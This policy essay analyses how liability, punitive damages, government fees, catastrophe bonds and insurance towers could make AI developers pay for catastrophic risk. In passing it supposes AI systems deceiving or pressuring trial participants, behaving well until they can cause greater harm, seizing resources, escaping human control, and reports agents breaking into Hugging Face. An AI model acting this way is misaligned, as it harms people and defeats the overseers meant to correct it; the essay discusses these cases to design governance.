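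Other federal proposals would expand liability. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft from September combines a duty of care with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The September draft's effect on who pays for harm would depend on whether victims could enforce the duty themselves and whether their state-law claims survived.

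Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then take control of both houses, and they are preparing new bills that include company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

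### The case for protecting developers

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that developers should seek a compromise before courts impose one. Judges created much of America's strict product liability without legislation, and they could extend it to AI. He suggests that developers could accept a regulator in return for limited liability, or that an industry body could set best practices and protect companies that follow them. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance, so they would not block new methods.

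Ball also proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers, setting out who pays for which losses. Developers who took part would be safe from accident lawsuits. A reader replied that the hard question is what a careless developer owes a stranger it has no contract with. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but the strangers would have no say in the amount.

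Weil's main criticism is that a liability shield encourages developers to do only what earns it, when they should be looking for any worthwhile way to reduce the risk. A clear standard is most useful where good practice is well established, but frontier developers are still working out what that is.

Ball doubts that his contracts would deal with catastrophes. He thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If he is right, shielding companies from liability for catastrophes would remove less deterrence than the earlier calculations suggest. But it would also do little to reduce excessive caution, since managers who ignore a risk don't overspend on preventing it.

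### Terms that keep the developer's stake

A legislature that wants to reward compliance can reduce damages instead of abolishing them. If using the safeguard in the deployment example cut the developer's damages by 40%, the developer would make 7 deployments. The net benefit would be 10.5, compared with 12.5 under full liability and zero under immunity. The developer would earn almost twice as much as under full liability, giving it a strong reason to comply.

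Protection can also expire. Suppose an immune developer must adopt the better safeguard, which cuts harm per deployment to 2, to renew its protection. It still makes 10 deployments, but the net benefit rises to 30, close to the 32 that full liability would produce. But somebody has to invent the safeguard first, and an immune developer has little reason to do so. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. A safe harbour could end protection at that point instead of on a fixed date.

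A developer should also lose protection if it hides a danger. Suppose it discovers a flaw that adds a 5% chance of a $1 billion incident, and disclosing the flaw would cost it $30 million in sales. With unconditional immunity, it would stay silent. If hiding the flaw made it liable, silence would cost it $50 million on average if victims could always prove what it knew. Disclosure would be cheaper only if they could prove it more than 60% of the time. If the rule covered only known dangers, developers would benefit from not looking for them, so it should also cover dangers that reasonable testing would have found.

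Finally, lawmakers could protect a developer only from damages above a required amount of insurance. With $20 billion of insurance priced according to its risk, the hypothetical developer would still save $40 million a year by buying the $20 million safeguard against ordinary incidents, and victims of those incidents would be paid. This design would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because the $100 million safeguard would save the developer, or even Alphabet, only $10 million a year.

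## What can be done about harm that no one could pay for?

Governments can charge developers for the risk before the harm happens, or forbid the most dangerous work. Suing afterwards fails because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and its insurers, and human extinction would leave no courts. Legal scholars have proposed charging in advance through punitive damages for smaller incidents, compulsory government fees and catastrophe bonds. Each depends on an estimate of the very small probability of a catastrophe.

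### Where damages stop working

In the AXRP podcast interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes several kinds of harm for which no one could collect full damages, including extinction, disasters that leave no working legal system, and disasters that cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion. The six companies compared earlier could together pay about $1.5 trillion.

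A government could borrow to help the victims of some of these disasters. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

The hypothetical developer's catastrophe would leave $450 billion of harm unpaid, which averages $450 million a year if the yearly chance is 0.1%. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters where compensation would not be feasible.

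Extinction would kill the developer's owners too, which gives them a personal reason to avoid it, but Weil thinks this reason is far too weak. He imagines a project with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the project's expected cost is $80 billion. That exceeds its expected earnings of $50 billion, even without counting future generations, yet its owners could still find it attractive.

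### Punitive damages for warning incidents

Weil would use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of disasters that nobody could ever sue over, and would impose them when a system causes a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover only their injuries, but the incident also shows that the developer released a system that might have done something far worse.

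Suppose the invented developer has a 2% yearly chance of a warning incident related to its catastrophe. With punitive damages of $22.5 billion, it would then pay the missing $0.45 billion a year on average. If courts gave it credit for the $100 million safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe, the award would fall to $11.25 billion. The developer would buy the safeguard, because it would save an expected $225 million a year in punitive damages and $25 million in its own losses from the catastrophe.

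The rarer the warnings, the larger the award has to be. The table leaves out compensation for the incident itself.

| Yearly chance of a warning incident | Punitive damages needed | Most the developer can pay | Average yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $450 million |
| 2% | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $450 million |
| 0.9% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $450 million |
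| 0.5% | $90 billion | $50 billion | $250 million |
| 0.1% | $450 billion | $50 billion | $50 million |

The full charge works only if warnings are at least nine times as common as the catastrophe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the same rule in general terms. Punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten. Insurance might not cover these awards, because some states, including California and New York, generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

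A developer may face many kinds of incident, and some reveal more about catastrophic risk than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm that no one could pay for, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from incidents that victims can sue over. *E*ₚ measures how much preventing this kind of incident also reduces the catastrophic risk. For example, if precautions halve the incidents, *E*ₚ is 1 when they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 when they cut it by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average across all incidents.

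Suppose the developer faces two kinds of incident, deception by its models and billing errors, and each has a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm. If *E*ₚ is 1 for deception and 0.2 for billing errors, the formula sets punitive damages of $37.5 billion for the first and $7.5 billion for the second. The average charge is still $0.45 billion a year, but it gives the developer five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent billing errors.

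Weil suggests that courts could measure *C*ₜ by the harm a system has actually done, since its developer would withdraw it after the incident. This would badly weaken the charge, because the victims' shares would add up to one and the developer would pay a total of $0.45 billion after an incident instead of $22.5 billion. With a 2% yearly chance of an incident, the expected payment would be $9 million a year.

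### Would warnings come first, and would courts hear of them?

An AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could get away with causing much greater harm. Weil accepts that liability would fail in that case, and suggests that governments might need to approve models before release, as the FDA does for drugs. He expects warnings from systems with narrower goals. For example, the system in the clinical trial might not mind getting caught once it had its results, and another system might try to seize resources and fail.

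OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing a catastrophe, so some dangerous behaviour does appear early. But one break-in isn't enough to estimate how many warnings to expect per catastrophe, and the sums depend on that ratio. Weil adds that the rule could work even if no incident ever happened, as long as developers expected to pay if one did.

A developer could also make warning incidents less likely without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it halved the chance of a warning incident to 1%. If courts kept the award at $22.5 billion, the developer would save $225 million a year and the public would be no safer from the catastrophe. A court that noticed the change would double the award. Weil concedes this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and it is why he wants the formula to give so much weight to *E*ₚ.

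Hiding an incident would be cheaper still. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law limits fines to $1 million, a tiny fraction of $22.5 billion. Courts could raise awards to make up for incidents that stay hidden, but if victims discovered fewer than 45% of incidents, the necessary award would exceed what the developer owns.

### Who would estimate the risk?

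A jury would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was when the developer trained or released the system. Weil proposes that testers estimate, for each route to disaster, whether the system was capable of it and how likely it was to try. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum estimate of the total, because testers may miss some routes. Testers shouldn't raise their estimate just because an incident later happened, since the developer couldn't have known it would happen.

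Experts disagree so widely about these probabilities that each side could easily find one to testify for it. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer responds to the damages it expects. But errors don't cancel out if the largest awards exceed the developer's assets. Suppose juries awarded $90 billion a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The average award would still be $22.5 billion, but the developer would pay only $12.5 billion on average, and the yearly charge would fall to $0.25 billion.

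The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which punitive damages rise with how many items the incident matches on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. The formula would give juries less freedom. Weil objects that the items aren't equally important and that many of them aren't yes-or-no questions. He would accept a simpler formula if it tracked the risk well, but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

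Trout doubts that such awards would make developers much safer. He argues the signal would be so noisy that a developer might do better to spend its money on lawyers.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A state legislature could drop that requirement for AI, but the limits that the US Supreme Court has placed on punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process would still apply.

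In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurer whose customers had suffered $1 million of harm. The Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit could be lower when the compensation was substantial. If the developer's warning incident did $1 billion of harm, a ratio of nine to one would allow $9 billion in punitive damages, or 40% of the amount Weil calculated, and a ratio of one to one would allow about 4%.

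An older case is more encouraging for Weil because it shows that courts can sometimes count harm that never happened when setting punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), a company made a false claim to oil and gas rights, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages. Stuart, in *Mean, Stupid Defendants*, explains that the Supreme Court upheld the award because of the harm the scheme could have done if it had succeeded.

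But the Supreme Court later limited whose harm punitive damages can punish. A jury had ordered a cigarette maker to pay a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked it to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Court ruled in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may consider the danger to others when judging how bad the conduct was, but may not punish the company for harming them. It also said that the potential harm that matters is harm to the person suing. Weil's damages would be mostly for potential harm to everyone else, so this ruling is probably the hardest obstacle for his plan.

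Weil thinks a statute could at least give developers fair notice of the penalty. A state could also collect the money as a fine, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines as well.

### A government fee with no need for warnings

Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong. Under his plan, every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to buy an indemnity from the government, which would promise to pay for disasters that private insurers can't cover. The fee for each training run would depend on its estimated risk. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities.

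A fee covering the unpaid part of the catastrophe would cost the hypothetical developer $450 million a year. The $100 million safeguard would cut the fee by $225 million, the same incentive Weil's damages would provide. But the fee doesn't depend on a warning, a victim or a jury, and the developer can afford it. The fee would work even for extinction, because the government would collect it beforehand.

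Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for its indemnity, because they depended only on a plant's power output and so rewarded no other precaution. His own plan could repeat this mistake, because he recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size.

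This is close to Weil's objection to taxing AI. A carbon tax is simple because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI models of equal size can pose very different risks. Weil prefers liability because he expects more to be known about a system's danger after it has caused some harm.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers underfund because their rivals can use the results too. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more backers. Under the formula he adopts, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One developer giving $9 million would bring no extra money from the government, while nine giving $1 million each would raise the project's total to $81 million. A developer could cheat by splitting one contribution among several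 companies it controlled, so the scheme would need checks against fraud.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

A weakness of surveys about rare disasters is that nobody can check the answers against what happens. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, is a method of paying people for honest answers even when nobody knows the right one.

Suppose the survey asks whether a model has at least a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. It would work like this:

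1. Each expert answers yes or no, and also predicts what share of the others will say yes.
2. The organisers compare the share who gave each answer with the average prediction for it.
3. Each expert earns a score equal to the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. An answer therefore pays well if it is more common than people predicted.
4. Experts also earn more for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to take that question seriously.

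Honest answers score well because people treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Suppose the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 60% of experts will find worrying evidence, and if it is safe, 20% will. An expert who finds such evidence predicts that 50% of the others will say yes, while one who finds none predicts 33%. If the model is dangerous, 60% say yes, but the average prediction is only about 43% (using the geometric mean, as Prelec does). Yes is therefore more common than predicted, and it scores 0.34.

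The table shows the score each expert can expect from step 3 before seeing the results, if everyone else is honest.

| What the expert found | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying evidence | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No worrying evidence | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by reporting honestly, but that doesn't make their estimates accurate. If every expert relied on the same tests and those tests missed a danger, they would all report too low a risk, and the scores wouldn't reveal the error. If they put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.01% when it was really 0.1%, the developer's fee would fall to $45 million, and halving the risk would save it only $22.5 million in fees.

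Developers would also have a reason to lie. If the fee were based on the average of 100 experts' estimates, a developer that reported zero instead of 0.1% would save about $4.5 million, so the payment for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout proposes that most respondents be independent experts. He also suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, though its rivals could then gain by exaggerating its risk.

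Collusion is harder to prevent. If all participants agreed to answer no and to predict that everyone else would too, each would score zero, but the developers' fees would collapse. Trout proposes fining colluders, rewarding whistleblowers and banning participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. He says the available studies of the method fit the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

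### What catastrophe bonds would cost and reveal

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happened, the collateral would already be available to help pay victims for the harm. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

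The contract has to define the event that triggers payment. A court's award of damages would be an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the harm. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability.

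Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Even $5 billion is only about 1% of the hypothetical developer's $450 billion shortfall. If investors accepted that the chance of its catastrophe was 0.1%, the same pricing would give a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%. Covering the whole shortfall would then cost $2.25 billion to $3.15 billion a year, at least five times the expected harm. On a $500 million bond, the $100 million safeguard would save the developer less than $2 million a year. Reti and Weil want an independent safety index to set part of the coupon, but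 bonds this small would hardly reward a safer developer however good the index was. They also suggest that regulators could require developers to buy the cover.

The bonds' price might still help people estimate the risk. A 12% coupon implies a 2% yearly chance of losing the whole investment if investors demand the expected loss plus five times that amount, but a 4% chance if they demand the expected loss plus only twice that amount. Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers admit. But investors might also refuse to buy because they dislike a risk they can't measure, or because they don't want to lose money just as their technology shares crash. The price would reveal almost nothing about the risk of extinction, since no investor would be alive to bear the loss.

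Reti and Weil report no sale or pilot of an AI catastrophe bond. The closest precedent is a $45 million cyber catastrophe bond that the insurer Beazley sold in January 2023.

### Should governments forbid some models instead?

Some researchers think governments should control the largest risks directly. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Stricter proposals would ban models above a certain capability, or the use of AI to improve AI.

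The economist Martin Weitzman gave a general reason for such limits in 1974. For a regulator unsure of the costs, a limit works better than a price if going slightly too far does much more damage than stopping slightly too soon. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody could correct the price afterwards.

A fee for extinction risk would also depend heavily on the estimated probability, and no survey can reliably tell a one-in-a-million yearly chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. If extinction is priced at $80 quadrillion, the first would mean a fee of $80 billion a year, which is more than the invented developer owns and so would amount to a ban. The second would mean a fee of $80 million a year, which the developer could easily pay.

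Weil replies that regulators would need to know even more to write good rules, because they would have to understand what makes a system safe as well as how dangerous it is. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) adds that approval gives a developer little reason to keep improving a system that has already passed. This criticism is right about a limit used alone. If the government banned only models with more than a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the hypothetical developer would pass without buying the $100 million safeguard. It would buy the safeguard if it also had to pay a fee on the remaining risk.

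Weil would combine the two approaches. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry that much insurance, and the developer could release the model only if it found an affordable policy. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still presenting a version of this plan in February 2026, with punitive damages for the risks that insurance can't cover.

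A limit is most useful alongside a fee when the two don't rely on the same estimate of risk. If experts underestimated the danger tenfold, the fee would be too low, and a ban based on their estimate would allow models that were too dangerous. A ban on using AI to improve AI would still apply, but it would also block some safe research.

Other countries would have to agree to such a ban, and Weil expects enforcing it globally to be extraordinarily difficult. One reason, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that if the United States kept restricting China's access to chips, better algorithms would be China's only chance of catching up, so China would be worse off accepting the ban than refusing it.

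## How could these devices be combined, and how might a developer escape them?

A government could combine these devices in layers, so that someone has agreed in advance to pay for each part of a loss. In the hypothetical developer's catastrophe, most of the incentive to take care comes from the top layer, which only a government could supply. That layer works only if the developer's fee rises and falls with the risk. Developers could try to escape by insuring with companies they own, moving abroad or giving their models away. A well-drafted law could prevent most of these escapes, but moving abroad is hard to stop.

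### A tower of cover

Large companies often buy insurance in layers because no single insurer wants to bear all of a very large loss. Each layer starts paying where the one below it stops, and insurers call the stack a tower.

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues sketched a layered insurance tower for AI catastrophes. They expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what those insurers can pay. For larger losses they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, shared liability among rival developers and a government backstop. They don't expect much from the bonds, which are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They call the sketch preliminary and its proportions illustrative.

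The table shows one possible tower for the hypothetical developer's $500 billion catastrophe. The developer pays $50 billion in total, private cover supplies $20 billion and the government pays the other $430 billion.

| Part of the loss | Who pays the next dollar | Developer's share of it | Advance price that could reward care |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | Developer | 100% | None needed |
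| $1 billion to $6 billion | Commercial insurers and developer | 20% | Insurance premium |
| $6 billion to $17 billion | Industry mutual | None, apart from any extra premium | Mutual's premium |
| $17 billion to $22 billion | Bond investors | None | Bond coupon |
| $22 billion to $70 billion | Developer, until its assets run out | 100% | None needed |
| $70 billion to $500 billion | Government | None | Government fee |

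The developer bears the whole cost of an ordinary $1 billion incident, so it has as much reason to prevent or contain one as it would without insurance. Once losses exceed $70 billion, the developer can lose nothing more, so only the fee can give it a reason to be careful about losses beyond that point.

The developer starts paying again at $22 billion so that its own money runs out before the government pays. If the government started paying at $22 billion instead, a perfectly priced fee would give the developer the same incentive. But if the fee were badly priced, the developer would have $48 billion less at stake.

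### What each layer adds

The $100 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. For each $1 billion of the loss that the developer pays itself or insures at a risk-based price, the safeguard saves it an average of $0.5 million a year. The table shows the saving under different versions of the tower, in millions of dollars a year.

| Version | From its own assets | From private cover | From the government fee | Total | Buys the safeguard? |
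|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | No |
| Risk-priced private cover only | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 | No |
| Full tower, all risk-priced | 25 | 10 | 215 | 250 | Yes |
| Full tower, flat private premiums | 25 | 0 | 215 | 240 | Yes |
| Full tower, flat government fee | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 | No |
| Full tower, fee based on half the true risk | 25 | 10 | 107.5 | 142.5 | Yes |

A flat government fee removes most of the incentive, though flat private premiums have little effect here. A free backstop would be just as bad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Trout and colleagues call this programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

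The fee can be quite inaccurate and still work, because the developer would buy the safeguard as long as the fee reflected at least about 30% of the true risk. Overlooking the risk that the safeguard reduces would do more damage. Suppose half the risk comes from criminals misusing the model and half from the model escaping human control, and the safeguard prevents only escapes. If the experts who set the fee overlooked escapes, the fee would still reflect half the true risk, but buying the safeguard wouldn't lower the fee, so the developer would save $35 million by not buying it.

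The fee can also reward a developer for limiting the damage from a disaster this large, which the lower layers can't do. The shutdown system that cuts the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would lower a fair fee by $400 million a year.

At $430 million a year, the fees would take a thousand years to reach $430 billion, so taxpayers would almost certainly pay most of the cost of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also ask for non-monetary commitments in return, such as security measures. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce.

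### Compulsory cover that is narrow, deep and closed to captives

Developers may not buy the private layers unless they have to. Trout warns against a broad requirement that would make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover each and let insurers choose what to exclude. Insurers would compete on price, wait for claims before studying the risk closely, and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own.

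His alternative would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need around $2 billion of cover or more. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or wider breakdowns caused by large numbers of AI agents. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive.

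Trout's conversations with insurers lead him to expect the ordinary market to fail well before $2 billion, probably not far above $500 million. He wants to use that failure to push developers into forming a mutual. If they didn't form one, the government would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool through which they share a risk none of them wants to take alone. He prefers the mutual because it would return surpluses to its members and probably invest more in preventing losses.

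If the requirement took effect before either institution was ready, developers would have to stop work, which Trout does not want. They could also have to stop after a disaster, if insurers withdrew cover or sharply raised its price. He recounts that after the 2001 attacks the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. A contract lasting several years would partly protect developers from a sudden withdrawal of cover.

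Even a perfectly priced $2 billion policy would give the developer little reason to adopt the $100 million safeguard, which would save it only $1 million a year in premiums. The case for Trout's requirement therefore rests on what the insurer would inspect and demand. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains why one insurer for a whole group might demand more precautions than its members would choose for themselves. A homeowner ignores the protection that fireproofing gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from it.

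Both proposals come partly from people who would profit from them. Trout works for AIUC, and his coauthors on the 2026 report include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and one employee each of Anthropic and OpenAI. The coauthors and their employers don't necessarily endorse every claim in the report. The nuclear industry is one place to check the idea against practice.

### How a nuclear mutual polices its members

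Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that insures essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best. It pays for damage to its members' own plants and for cleaning them up. Separate insurance covers harm to the public.

Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, gave US regulators a copy of NEIL's main policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. For the year from April 2014, the plant paid $4.8 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover per accident. The deductible for most losses was $2.5 million, which is far too small to make a utility careful about a serious accident, so NEIL relied on other terms for that.

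NEIL could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. If it found a dangerous condition, it could ask the plant to take the equipment out of service, and suspend cover for that equipment at once if the plant refused. If the plant broke one of NEIL's binding safety standards, NEIL could raise the plant's premium and deductible, normally from the 31st day after giving notice. The plant could ask for an exemption, but if NEIL refused, the increases applied from the original date, even if an accident had happened in the meantime.

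Members also help cover one another's losses. After large losses, NEIL can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium, which was $47.85 million for South Texas. A member can't avoid this by cancelling its policy, because NEIL can make the demand for up to six years after the policy year ends. AM Best reports that NEIL has never used this power. To make sure members could pay, NEIL requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral.

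NEIL gets much of its information from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that utilities let NEIL read its confidential evaluations of their plants. A utility that INPO suspended would find it harder to get insurance, though INPO had never needed to suspend one. South Texas's policy would end automatically if INPO suspended the plant and NEIL did not hear about it within five business days.

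INPO reports that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most had none by 2007. Regulators were inspecting the same plants throughout, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the mutual or from INPO.

An AI mutual could copy NEIL's inspections and binding standards, but it would need different penalties. When NEIL suspends cover, the utility bears the risk to its own property, but if an AI mutual suspended liability cover, victims could go unpaid. The mutual should therefore pay victims first and then recover the money from a developer that broke the rules, as far as the developer can pay.

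An AI mutual would also need a different way to raise money. In the tower above, a fair premium for the mutual's $11 billion layer would be $11 million a year. If six developers like this one each paid ten times that amount after the catastrophe, they would raise only $660 million. If the developer at fault were bankrupt, the other five would each have to pay $2.2 billion to cover the layer, or 200 times the annual premium. The mutual would therefore have to collect large sums in advance or bind its members to much larger payments. NEIL itself reinsures some of its risk through a pool run by ANI, a group of commercial insurers.

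### Could a mutual shut out new competitors?

A mutual owned by rival developers could set rules that favor its existing members. In 2007, INPO's board consisted of 14 senior executives from its member utilities, and its council of outsiders could only advise. Devanney, a critic of the arrangement, argues that the big utilities control INPO in practice and "are not inclined to welcome new competition". He adds that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

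New companies may also be slow to join. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* found that Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy had not committed to INPO's programmes, though they said they might. This doesn't show that INPO excluded any of them.

The danger would be greater for AI if the law required cover that only the mutual sold, because the mutual could then stop a competitor from operating by refusing to insure it. Even a reasonable rule, such as requiring members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, could have this effect. A start-up with $100 million would probably lack the rating and might have no collateral to spare.

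Trout answers that captives would be worse for competition, since the richest developers would insure themselves and leave smaller ones without cover. He also suggests that the cover required of smaller developers could grow with their activity. Lawmakers could go further and require the mutual to accept any developer that met published safety standards, and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator. Inspectors should work for the mutual rather than for a rival, because they would see models and security arrangements that competitors would want to copy.

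### How a developer might escape

The more closely a tower's charges match a developer's risk, the more the developer gains by escaping the tower. The table lists five ways to escape, the sign that would reveal each, and a clause that could block it.

| Escape | Warning sign | Blocking clause |
|---|---|---|
| Using a captive, directly or behind another insurer | The developer's group reinsures most of the policy | The insurer must keep a large share of the risk and pass none to the developer's group |
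| Moving abroad | A foreign affiliate takes over training while the customers stay | Anyone selling access in the country must have cover and leave collateral there |
| Releasing the model for others to run | Usage moves to outside hosts | Cover starts at training and includes harm from released copies |
| Mislabelling incidents | Cloud records or customers' claims don't match the developer's reports | Outsiders keep the logs, and hiding an incident brings a large penalty |
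| Buying a policy full of exclusions | The premium is far below the expected loss | The law lists what the policy must cover and lets victims ignore other exclusions |

OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive insurer, according to a press report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). Aon's head of cyber risk said that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that build models, so OpenAI may have had little choice. But a captive adds no money for victims and no independent check on the developer.

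Trout's rating requirement would not rule out fronting, in which a highly rated insurer sells the developer a policy but passes most of the risk to a captive, an insurer the developer owns. Suppose the policy is for $20 billion and the insurer reinsures 95% of it with the captive, which the developer has funded from its own $50 billion. After a catastrophe, the insurer pays victims $20 billion but recovers $19 billion from the captive. The policy adds only $1 billion to what victims can collect, and the insurer has little reason to inspect the developer.

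A clause that applies to sales would cover a developer that moved its laboratories abroad but kept selling to the country's customers. If the developer gave up those customers, the clause would no longer apply, even though its models could still harm people in the country. Only an agreement with the developer's new host country could address that harm.

A developer could also release its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. The developer might then argue that whoever deployed the model should pay for any harm. But the developer could no longer monitor or withdraw the copies, so the government would have to collect the fee in advance. If a released model kept the same 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe for five years, the fee for the top layer would be about $2.15 billion. A charge that large would stop many releases, including some that would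 help researchers and small companies, so developers should pay almost nothing to release a model that could do little harm.

Mislabelling an incident is tempting because outsiders may never find out. A developer could record a model's escape as a routine test failure, or blame a customer for it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to demand a detailed investigation in a standard format before settling a major claim. That would help only with incidents that lead to claims, so developers could still hide near misses. If reporting a near miss would raise a developer's fees by $100 million, and outsiders would discover a concealed one a quarter of the time, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $400 million to deter concealment.

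Exclusions can defeat compulsory cover without anyone breaking the law. If half the risk of the catastrophe came from attacks on power grids and the $20 billion of private cover excluded them, the safeguard would save the developer $5 million a year in premiums instead of $10 million, and victims of such an attack would get none of the $20 billion. The law would also need to apply to the developer's entire corporate group, so that the developer couldn't put its models in a thinly funded subsidiary. It would also have to bar the developer from insuring the first $1 billion, which the developer is supposed to pay itself.
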